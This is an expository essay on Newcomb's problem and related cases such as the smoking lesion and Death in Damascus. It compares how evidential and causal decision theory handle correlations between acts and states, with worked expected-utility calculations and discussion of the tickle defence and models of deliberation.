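# Evidential and causal correlation in Newcomb-like decision problems, and whether one theory can formalise both consistently

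## Newcomb's problem and the correlations to be explained

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In its best-known theories, the agent weighs the possible outcomes of each available act by their probability and takes the act with the best weighted average. These theories diverge in Newcomb-like problems, in which the choice is evidence about a state of the world that it does not cause. For example, someone may have predicted the choice the night before, or a near-duplicate of the agent may face the same choice. The probability of an outcome can then be understood in more than one way, and the two main theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), use different interpretations. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, attributes part of the long stalemate between them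 to the lack of a common modelling language, since authors use different formalisms and often leave the key notions undefined. Whether a single formal theory can treat all these correlations consistently is still an open question.

### The basic quantities

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she does not, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1,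 and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. If she compared the acts only within each result, she would wrongly conclude that studying is a waste of effort, because not studying has the higher utility both if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8).

The probability of A conditional on B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and we consider both equally likely. Before any toss, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5. The probability of heads on both tosses is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so the probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The result of the first toss is good evidence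 about the result of the second but does not cause it.

A causal graph is a diagram without loops whose arrows run from causes to direct effects, with probabilities attached. For the coin, an arrow runs from the bias to each toss, and no arrow joins the tosses. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that lead into it. Laying the coin on the table heads up, instead of tossing it, is an intervention on the first toss. The coin's position is then no evidence about its bias, so the probability of heads on the second toss stays at 0.5. Conditioning on a first head would raise that probability to 0.82. EDT and CDT differ in which of these two kinds of probability they use to evaluate decisions.

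### The problem and its two arguments

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices sets out two boxes for an agent. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this but not the prediction. Once the being has filled the boxes, the agent takes either the second box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's version. Most later writers leave the $1,000 in plain view, which doesn't change the structure of the problem.

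| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two arguments in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The expected-utility argument is that an agent should take one box, because the being will almost certainly have foreseen the choice, leaving an agent who takes both with $1,000 and an agent who takes one with the million. The dominance argument is that an agent should take both, because the million is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one. Of the first 148 readers who had written to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, 89 were for one box and 37 for both. Another 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four thought no such predictor could exist.

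At first, the dominance argument seems to repeat the student's mistake. The student went wrong because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies, and the chance that the million is there likewise seems to depend on what the agent takes. Schmidtz and Wright relabel the columns "the being is right" and "the being is wrong", and the dominance disappears, because one-boxing is better in the first column and two-boxing in the second. This suggests a rule that Nozick formulated in the original essay: an agent should use dominance only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, and otherwise calculate with conditional probabilities.

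Nozick then rejected the rule because of a case about inheritance. A man knows that his father is either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, whether or not he has the disease, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since nothing the man does now can alter who his father was. In this case the probabilities of the states do vary with the act and dominance still looks right, so Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state. Schwarz likewise traces the split between the theories to the kind of independence they require between the acts and the states in the table, which is probabilistic for followers of EDT and causal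 for followers of CDT.

### The numbers

EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Where A is an act, S ranges over the possible states and u is utility,

V(A) = sum over S of P(S | A) × u(A, S).

CDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility when only the act's causal effects may vary. Causal decision theorists have written this down in several ways, which agree about Newcomb's problem. There the relevant state is the prediction, which the act cannot influence, so its probability stays the same whichever act the agent is considering:

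U(A) = sum over S of P(S) × u(A, S).

To get numbers out of these formulas one needs the predictor's accuracy, R. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines it as the probability that the prediction is right given the act actually chosen, and takes it to be the same for both acts. Let R be 0.9, and let utility be proportional to money. For EDT:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

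V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For CDT, suppose the agent's credence that the million is there is 0.5:

U(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The 0.5 makes no difference to the ranking. Put any credence q in its place and the comparison is between $1,000,000q and $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing stays ahead by the same thousand dollars. The EDT comparison, on the other hand, does depend on R. One-boxing wins when

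$1,000,000 × R > $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R),

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Several of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* had already worked this out. At R = 0.51, hardly better than a coin, EDT still compares $510,000 with $491,000.

So the conflict does not need a near-perfect predictor, although many presentations of the puzzle suggest that it does. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were just ten times the small one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue more generally that a predictor slightly better than random is enough if the stakes are high enough, and they think problems with this structure are fairly common. Nozick thought near-certainty crucial and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if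 the predictor were right with probability 0.6. Neal, who favours two-boxing with predictors of that kind, disagrees and thinks many people would still take one. Whoever is right about how people would choose, a follower of EDT who takes one box at 0.9 has no reason within the theory to take both at 0.6, where the expected payoffs are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

The words "given the act actually chosen" in the definition of R matter because a predictor can be right most of the time without any skill. Suppose a predictor always writes "both boxes", in a population where nine people in ten take both. It is right 90% of the time, but the one-boxers all find an empty box. The act carries no information about the prediction, and EDT favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a high overall success rate does not supply the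 conditional probabilities that the one-boxing calculation uses. Neal answers that one should stipulate the conditional version, since it measures the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people take one box. This seems right, but it means that "a predictor who is right 90% of the time" does not fully specify the problem.

### Where the correlation comes from

A correlation between an act and a state it does not cause can arise in at least three ways, and the differences matter for any formal treatment.

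An act and an outcome may be correlated because they share a cause. In Nozick's inheritance case, a gene influences both the choice of career and the disease. Most medical examples in the literature have this structure, including the smoking lesion, in which a genetic defect disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

Predictor-based correlation arises because someone has forecast the choice. Its causal graph can resemble the gene's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents one version of Newcomb's problem with arrows from the agent's predisposition to both the prediction and the decision. A good predictor differs from a gene in how the correlation behaves when the agent starts deciding in a different way. A man who changes his mind about careers after reading a book on decision theory does not change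 his genes, but a predictor who examines him afterwards may well notice the change. Sjölander marks this difference with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Forecasts can stay accurate after somebody teaches the agent a new theory if the predictor picks up things that the theory affects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. They may become less accurate if the predictor uses only facts that the theory does not affect, such as age and sex.

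The remaining source of correlation is another agent who copies, duplicates or resembles the chooser. This can be called "mimetic correlation", though the term is not standard in the literature. The usual example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, in which each player's cooperation is a sign, but not a cause, of the other's. The other agent must match the choice without having seen it. If an imitator watched the choice and then repeated it, the choice would cause the imitation, and EDT and CDT would agree.

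Predictors and copies may not be very separate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treats simulation as the clearest example of a predictive process. To find out whether someone will take the thousand, one builds a replica of that person, places it in a replica of the predicament, and sees what it does. Lewis adds that the process may run before, during or after the real choice. On this view, a twin in the next cell is already a predictor of sorts, even if nobody reads off the result. The categorising predictors that Neal describes, however, use facts such as a participant's education and blood pressure, together with records of what similar people chose, rather than anything like a replica. A theory built around replicas would need a further account of these predictors.

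### Four tests for a formal account

A formal account of these problems must specify which things are correlated and how the probabilities are related, without contradicting the story it formalises. Every proposal should meet four requirements.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the probabilities in the two classic arguments cannot all come from one distribution. In their reconstruction, the one-boxer lets the predictor set the probability of each prediction given the choice, and lets the agent set the probability of each choice. The two-boxer lets the agent set the probability of each choice given the prediction, and make it the same for both predictions. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever act the agent performs, and the agent resolves to take both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction. The agent's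 resolution makes choice and prediction independent, so the probability of a "one box" prediction must be the same whether the agent takes one box or two. But the predictor's accuracy makes those probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. No joint distribution satisfies both assumptions unless the agent is certain to perform one of the acts. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two sides are playing different games, and that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which.

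Neal replies that the independence reading discards the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem, and that CDT does not need this reading. The prediction can depend probabilistically on the act without depending on it causally, and a causal decision theorist deliberately does not condition on the act. If each act has a credence of 0.5 and each prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right, the four combinations of act and prediction have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. EDT and CDT can both use this distribution without inconsistency. EDT uses the probability of the million conditional on each act, which is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, while CDT uses the overall probability, which is 0.5. That overall probability depends on the agent's credence p that it will take one box, and equals 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. An agent fully convinced by the dominance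 argument has p close to zero, and should expect the million with a probability of only about 0.1. CDT's expected payoffs are then roughly $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is still better because it dominates, but in problems without a dominant act, this kind of shift in credence during deliberation can change which act looks best.

The graph should have no loops. This is easy to arrange in the ordinary problem. An arrow from the decision to the prediction would reproduce the right conditional probabilities, but as MacDermott and colleagues note, it would not be causal, so a causal graph needs an earlier variable that influences both. When the boxes are transparent, however, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, so the prediction influences the decision. If the prediction also has to track that decision, the graph has a loop.

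The stated accuracy of a predictor or copy should hold whatever the agent decides. With transparent boxes, an agent might resolve to take one box if the million is absent and both if it is present. A predictor who fills the box when it forecasts one-boxing, and leaves it empty otherwise, will then be wrong every time, despite a stated accuracy of 99%. MacDermott and colleagues stress that no assumption about causation is to blame, since this agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim. Chance raises a similar difficulty in the ordinary problem, because an agent who decides by tossing a fair coin reduces the predictor's accuracy to one half. In Nozick's version, the second box stays empty if the being predicts that the agent will choose at random. This discourages coin-tossing but does not explain how a predictor could be accurate about it. The accuracy claimed for a copy must also hold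 whatever the agent decides, and "she will do whatever I do" is a much stronger claim than "people like us usually choose alike".

The last requirement is that one rule apply, unchanged, to every case. Nozick asked one-boxers how they distinguish Newcomb's problem from the inheritance case, where hardly anyone would give up the academic career. He granted that whatever makes one case obvious and the other hard might also justify deciding them differently, so anyone who draws the parallel must explain why one is less clear than the other. Even so, a follower of EDT who takes one box and the academic job has to find the difference within the theory, for instance in what the man already knows about his own inclinations. CDT treats the gene, the predictor and the twin alike, and its followers accept that they will usually go home with $1,000. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses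 the best output for its decision function, counting everything that depends on that output. This requires a graph showing what depends on what, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover those dependences by observation and experiment. Until someone can, it is hard to tell whether a defender of FDT has applied the same rule to two cases or has drawn each graph to fit the answer that seemed right.

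## Evidential dependence: conditional probability and screening off

In EDT, an act is relevant to a state only through the probability of the state given the act. EDT's recommendation in a Newcomb-like problem therefore depends on where those probabilities come from and what the agent already knows when using them. Defenders of EDT have often argued that the troublesome correlations disappear for an agent with enough self-knowledge.

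### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. An act is just a proposition that the agent has the power to make true, and the agent can have a credence in it as it can in a proposition about the weather. Take any proposition p, and list mutually exclusive ways p1, p2 and so on in which it could be true, leaving none out. The desirability of p is then

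Des(p) = Des(p1) × P(p1 | p) + Des(p2) × P(p2 | p) + …

If p is an act A, and each way p can be true combines A with one state, this is the formula for V(A) in the previous section.

Des(p) is the same however one divides p up. Suppose p1 can come about in two ways, q and r. Applying the formula to p1 gives Des(p1) = Des(q) × P(q | p1) + Des(r) × P(r | p1). Multiplying by P(p1 | p) turns P(q | p1) into P(q | p) and P(r | p1) into P(r | p), so the single term for p1 becomes two terms with the same total. For example, in Newcomb's problem with an accuracy of 0.9, relabelling the columns "the being is right" and "the being is wrong" leaves the values at $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

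The CDT formula lacks this property because it weights each column by its unconditional probability. If the columns are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it also yields $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so a causal decision theorist would have to take one box. Causal decision theorists therefore restrict the columns. Lewis, for instance, required them to be dependency hypotheses, complete accounts of how outcomes causally depend on the agent's present acts. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) counts EDT's freedom from such restrictions as a merit.

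EDT instead needs a joint credence over acts and states, that is, a probability for every combination of the two. Because calculating P(S | A) requires dividing by P(A), it is undefined when the agent gives A probability zero. An agent certain that it will take both boxes therefore has no defined desirability for one-boxing to compare with that of two-boxing. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) presents a formal model of EDT that evaluates an act by discarding every possibility in which the agent does something else, then rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This rescaling is impossible if no possibilities remain. The same problem arises for acts on a continuous scale, where each exact value can have probability zero. Di Lavore and Román handle that case by using conditional distributions that the underlying model already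 supplies. This still does not fix a value for an act that the agent has ruled out altogether, since any conditional distribution fits such an act equally well.

### The smoking lesion in numbers

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Di Lavore and Román give smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −1,000. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 people have the lesion. It gives 80% of carriers an urge to smoke, and 20% of non-carriers also have the urge. Smoking rates are 90% among people with the urge and 10% among those without it. Carriers have a 0.5 chance of cancer and non-carriers a 0.1 chance, whether or not they smoke.

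| | Lesion, smokes | Lesion, abstains | No lesion, smokes | No lesion, abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| No urge | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |

Consider an agent who regards herself as a random member of this population and has not yet thought about her own desires. Of the 500 smokers, 370 have the lesion, and of the 500 abstainers, 130 do. Her probability of cancer is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.396 if she smokes and 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.204 if she abstains. So

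V(smoke) = 1 − 1,000 × 0.396 = −395

V(abstain) = −1,000 × 0.204 = −204

and by EDT she should abstain. By CDT she should smoke, because the probability of cancer is 0.3 whichever act she considers, which gives −299 against −300. Almost everyone sides with CDT here.

Now suppose she notices the urge before choosing. Only the top row of the table still applies to her. In that row, 360 of the 450 smokers and 40 of the 50 abstainers have the lesion, which is 80% of each group. Her probability of cancer is 0.42 either way, so V(smoke) is −419 and V(abstain) is −420. If she looks for an urge and finds none, the bottom row applies, where 20% of each group have the lesion, and the values are −179 and −180. Smoking has the higher value by one unit in both rows. Finding the urge raises her probability of cancer, but she finds it before she chooses, and abstaining does not then lower that probability.

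### The tickle defence

This argument is the "tickle defence" of EDT. The urge screens off the act: once she knows about the urge, the correlation between smoking and the lesion vanishes. Ellery Eells generalised the argument in the early 1980s to cases where the agent feels no particular urge. Eells's substitute is a proposition T, later called the "metatickle", that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the steps, with C for the common cause, A for the act and S for the state the agent cares about:

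1. The common cause can affect a rational agent's act only by affecting her beliefs and desires. So once these are given, the cause makes no further difference to the act: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1, and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no evidence about the cause: P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
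4. The act is therefore no evidence about the state either: P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

The last step also requires that the act be connected to the state only through the common cause. This holds in the lesion case, where cancer depends only on the lesion.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant that challenges the opening step, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz (2021) accepts Ahmed's reply that the agent's real option is then trying to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Eells also set aside causes that work by changing the agent's decision rule, on the ground that the agent believes any such influence is insignificant. This premise is harder to accept when the problem involves a predictor, who may well forecast a choice from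 the theory the agent follows.

In the table, V(abstain) for someone with the urge is calculated from the 50 people who have the urge and abstain. If everyone with the urge smoked, there would be no abstainers with the urge to condition on, and V(abstain) would be undefined. The defence is therefore also limited to agents who know the desires behind their choice but are not yet certain what they will choose.

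### Whose frequencies?

The figure of 0.74 is a frequency among all smokers, while Jeffrey's formula uses this agent's credence that she has the lesion given that she smokes. She belongs to many classes with different frequencies, including smokers, smokers with an urge, and people who calculate expected utilities before deciding whether to smoke. There may be no records for the class that most resembles her.

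Suppose she follows EDT, and the lesion makes nobody more or less likely to follow it. Suppose also that all EDT followers do the calculation above before examining their desires, and so abstain. Half of them have the lesion, as in the whole population. If she abstains, her probability of having the lesion is therefore 0.5, and the lower figure of 0.26 applies to people who abstained for other reasons. It is less clear what she should believe on the supposition that she smokes, since no EDT follower does. According to Schwarz, Ahmed argues similarly that if she abstains only because smoking would be bad news, she learns only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which is not evidence about her genes.

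Schwarz answers with a modified case. The gene now causes a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers prefer smoking and having cancer to abstaining and not having cancer. All of them smoke, and on either theory they are right to. The agent lacks the gene but does not know this. She slightly prefers smoking and strongly wants to avoid cancer. If she abstains, she can be confident that she lacks the gene, so by EDT she should abstain, whereas by CDT she should smoke. Restricting the reference class to agents who follow EDT does not remove the correlation, because carriers who follow EDT also smoke. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, and it works only if the agent cannot tell how strong her own desires are.

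In some cases the appropriate class is easy to find. Schwarz describes an agent who has taken a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. An experimenter says that the agent faced the same two boxes yesterday, after taking the same pill and with the same information. The experimenter adds that the opaque box now holds $1,000 if the agent took only that box yesterday, and nothing otherwise. The agent has seen this procedure work repeatedly on other people, including the same person on successive days. The relevant frequency is how often people choose the same way when they face the same choice again under the same conditions, and a thoughtful agent has no obvious reason to consider itself an exception.

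### Deliberation as a process

Eells's argument leaves it unclear when the agent learns T. Jeffrey answered that people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation, by which time the act provides no further evidence. In the 1980s Brian Skyrms tested this answer by modelling deliberation as a gradual process, and the results were not what Jeffrey and Eells had hoped for.

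In the model, the agent's credence that it will take both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls while one-boxing does. Skyrms represented growing self-knowledge by letting the gap between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) shrink to zero as the agent approaches certainty about either act. The gap is wide for an agent that starts out undecided, so it leans towards one box. As it becomes more certain of taking one box, the gap narrows until the two acts have equal value. Deliberation stops there, with the agent almost sure of taking one box. An agent ends up two-boxing only if it starts out nearly certain that it will.

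Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. The gap no longer depends on how certain the agent is about its act. At each moment two things happen:

- The credence in two-boxing moves in the direction of whichever act now has the higher evidential value, as in Skyrms's model.
- P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) move towards each other, and once equal they stay equal.

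The following stages, with the usual prizes, show the effect when the two conditional probabilities always sum to 1.

| P(million given one box) | P(million given both) | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | Credence in two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | falls |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 | falls |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 | pauses |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | rises |

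In Skyrms's model, deliberation would end once the two acts had equal value. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there while act and state are still correlated, because there may be more to learn. As deliberation continues, the correlation keeps shrinking, two-boxing comes to have the higher value, and the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes. The agent ends with even odds on the million because the model makes the million's probabilities conditional on each act sum to 1. If they vary separately, the agent still ends up two-boxing, but it can finish with other beliefs, for instance that the box is certainly empty. A probability conditional on one act is undefined when the agent is certain of the other, so Huttegger defines it there by continuity with nearby points.

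The result holds for a wide range of equations because it depends only on the directions of movement. But the model assumes that the correlation fades. Huttegger argues that we should expect this if deliberation generates information and the agent's attitudes eventually capture all the information about acts and states. Huttegger calls the proposal modest and restricts full reconciliation to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse.

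Even with that restriction, the agreement does not extend to every problem. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, in which Death, a reliable predictor, waits for Tereza in either Damascus or Aleppo. Staying in Damascus gives her 10 if Death is in Aleppo and 0 if he is in Damascus. Fleeing to Aleppo reduces her outcome by one unit, giving her 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo. The two acts have equal evidential value when P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) sum to 0.9. If these probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts, their sum stays the same, so her starting point determines where she ends. Starting from 0.01 and 0.99, which sum to 1, she becomes certain that she will stay. A deliberating causal decision theorist instead ends up undecided, with a credence in fleeing somewhat below one half. The theories agree only under special assumptions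 about how fast the various quantities change, and Khan thinks these assumptions make the agreement look forced.

### What introspection can miss

The tickle defence requires very good self-knowledge when one prize is much larger than the other. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the gap between the two conditional probabilities of the large prize is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and introspection removes 99% of it, leaving probabilities of, say, 0.504 and 0.496. EDT still favours taking one box, by $504,000 to $497,000.

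The same thing happens with the lesion if the agent can misread her own urges. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about whether she has the urge, and she judges that she has it. Among people who make this judgement, nearly all the smokers have the urge, but about a third of the abstainers do not. From the table, her probability of cancer is 0.419 if she smokes and 0.343 if she abstains, so by EDT she should abstain after all, even though the tickle is fairly reliable.

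A predictor can also use facts that the agent has no access to, such as eye movements or the past choices of people with similar blood pressure. Huttegger grants that an agent may rationally believe that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides, and that the correlation may then survive deliberation. Such an agent does not act with integrity, in Huttegger's sense, because it believes that something besides its reasons is moving it. Lewis considered such cases the main weakness of the tickle defence. He accepted that if rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. Huttegger replies that one can compare the best versions of two theories without asking whether a given agent can follow them.

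Schwarz denies that ideal rationality requires this self-knowledge. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility relative to its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could do this consistently while knowing nothing about them. Schwarz also argues that deliberation does not supply the missing knowledge in time. While the agent is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news, and once she is certain, the value of abstaining is undefined. This is a good reply to the suggestion that making up one's mind is itself the tickle. It has less force against Huttegger's model, in which the correlation fades separately from the agent's certainty, although one has to accept without argument that it does fade.

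### Credences about one's own act

Jeffrey's formula and both models of deliberation use a probability for the agent's own act. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that an agent should have no such credence while deciding, a thesis Levi called "deliberation crowds out prediction". James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, among others, reject this thesis.

In Levi's argument, an agent can do either a or b and prefers a, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she does a. She can buy the ticket and then do a, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If her credence that she will do a is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, then that credence is 1. But an agent who is certain of doing a no longer treats b as a serious possibility, so principles of choice have no option left to rule out. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*,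 concludes only that an agent cannot use credences about her own options to compute expected values in that decision, not that such credences are incoherent. Spohn and Levi both consider them useless for deliberation.

Rabinowicz objects that being ready to buy the ticket and do a does not mean being ready to buy the ticket by itself. An agent who doubts that she will do a might refuse it. Levi answers that if she has such doubts, the act is not under her control and she is not deliberating. Joyce objects that the argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. This seems right, since the ticket gives her a new reason to do a and so affects the belief it is supposed to measure.

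There is still something odd about predicting one's own choices. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who agrees that he ought to save a windfall, but says he will probably gamble it away and that anyone who knows him would say the same. He seems to be speculating about something that is his to decide. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a decision as a view of one's future based on reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. These points show that a credence is a poor substitute for a decision, but not that the friend lacks a credence.

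Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, objects that the gaps Levi's thesis would leave in an agent's beliefs would spread. If a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not have a credence about whether she will worry either. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, it would be misleading to report that figure as her confidence while she is considering new evidence. They add that a model could keep her old figure and flag it as under review, and that whether to call the flagged figure a credence is largely a matter of terminology. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reach a similar verdict on Joyce, arguing that Levi's thesis holds in a model that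 defines credence by betting behaviour but fails in a trivial extension of that model.

If an agent has no credence P(A) that it will perform act A, the conditional probability P(S | A) cannot be defined as a ratio, and a follower of EDT has to treat it as a basic quantity. That would remove the difficulty about acts with probability zero but leave open where the basic quantities come from. CDT would need another way to set its probability for the million, which depends on the agent's credence that it will take one box. The models of Skyrms and Huttegger would lose the variable they depend on. Huttegger sets aside the dispute over whether agents can have these credences and assumes that they can.

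### Reading causation off the evidence

Huw Price has used the special position of the deliberating agent to bring EDT and CDT together. One of his early examples, discussed in Dohrn's *Egan and Agents*, is a chocolate lover whose pre-migraine state causes both a craving for chocolate and, later, a migraine. Eating chocolate is therefore a statistical sign of migraine. Price questions whether the chocolate lover can adopt the conditional credences the statistics suggest while deciding whether to eat chocolate. If not, EDT gives the chocolate lover no reason to abstain.

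In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses this to propose that the meaning of "cause" should include the principle that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences EDT uses. Where a correlation disappears from the agent's point of view, as with the chocolate, the agent should not regard the act as a cause. If the correlation remains however the agent reflects, as it might with a supernatural predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent should regard its choice as a cause of the earlier prediction. EDT and CDT then agree on one-boxing in the supernatural case and on eating the chocolate. Price models this on Lewis's view that nothing counts as chance unless knowledge of it could constrain rational credence.

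Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, support the proposal with an example from Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and months of investigation turn up no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence per "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem, since silence saves tuppence whatever the envelope holds. A causal decision theorist who rejects the practice because causes cannot come after their effects has to explain why that rule should constrain rational action. One who instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as a means cannot then use causation to determine what is rational.

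The main criticism, which Price anticipates, is that the reconciliation is a verbal trick, because relabelling a correlation as causal does not change which acts are rational. Schwarz objects that we can clearly understand a case in which the contents of the box depend evidentially but not causally on the choice, and that Newcomb's problem simply stipulates this. Dohrn offers a different revision that does not change the meaning of "cause". The chocolate lover is either in the pre-migraine state or not, and his choice cannot change that, so when he compares his options, one of the two imagined acts is bound to mislead him about his state. Where an agent can foresee that EDT would mislead it in this way, Dohrn recommends calculating with made-up conditional credences that are equal for both acts.

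Price and Liu's challenge requires causal decision theorists to give an account of causation that explains why it should guide choice. But the proposal gives no independent way to settle a disputed case. On Price's view, one must establish which correlations persist for a deliberating agent before drawing the causal arrows, so the graph cannot add anything to the conditional credences one already has.

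## Causal dependence through counterfactuals

On Price's proposal, what counts as a cause depends on an agent's evidence. The founders of CDT instead wanted a measure of what an act would bring about that could differ from what the act is evidence for. Most of them used counterfactuals, conditionals of the form "if I did A, S would result". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that all the founding versions of the theory rely on such conditionals, but differ in how they interpret them and in how much they assume there is a definite fact about what would happen.

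### Two formulas

Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates two ways to suppose something with the hypothesis that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened, the likely answer is that Hitler would have used them. If we instead add the hypothesis to what we already know, including that he used none, we conclude that something must have stopped him. CDT uses the first kind of supposition, and the conditional probabilities in EDT express the second.

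Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned the first kind into a formula. Writing A □→ S for "if I did A, S would result",

U(A) = sum over S of P(A □→ S) × u(A, S).

On the usual account, A □→ S is true if S holds in the closest possible worlds to ours where the agent does A. These worlds share the actual past until about the time of the act, depart from it just enough for the act to happen, and then follow the actual laws of nature. Philosophers call this reading "non-backtracking" because supposing a different act does not involve supposing a different history.

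In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are fixed before the agent chooses. If the million is there, it would be there whichever act the agent chose, so P(one box □→ million) and P(both boxes □→ million) both equal q, the agent's credence that it is there. The formula therefore gives $1,000,000q for one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 for both.

The formula also solves the problem of relabelling the columns as "the being is right" and "the being is wrong". If the agent took one box, the being would be right if and only if the million is there, which has probability q. If the agent took both, the being would be right if and only if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − q. With these probabilities, the formula gives the same two values.

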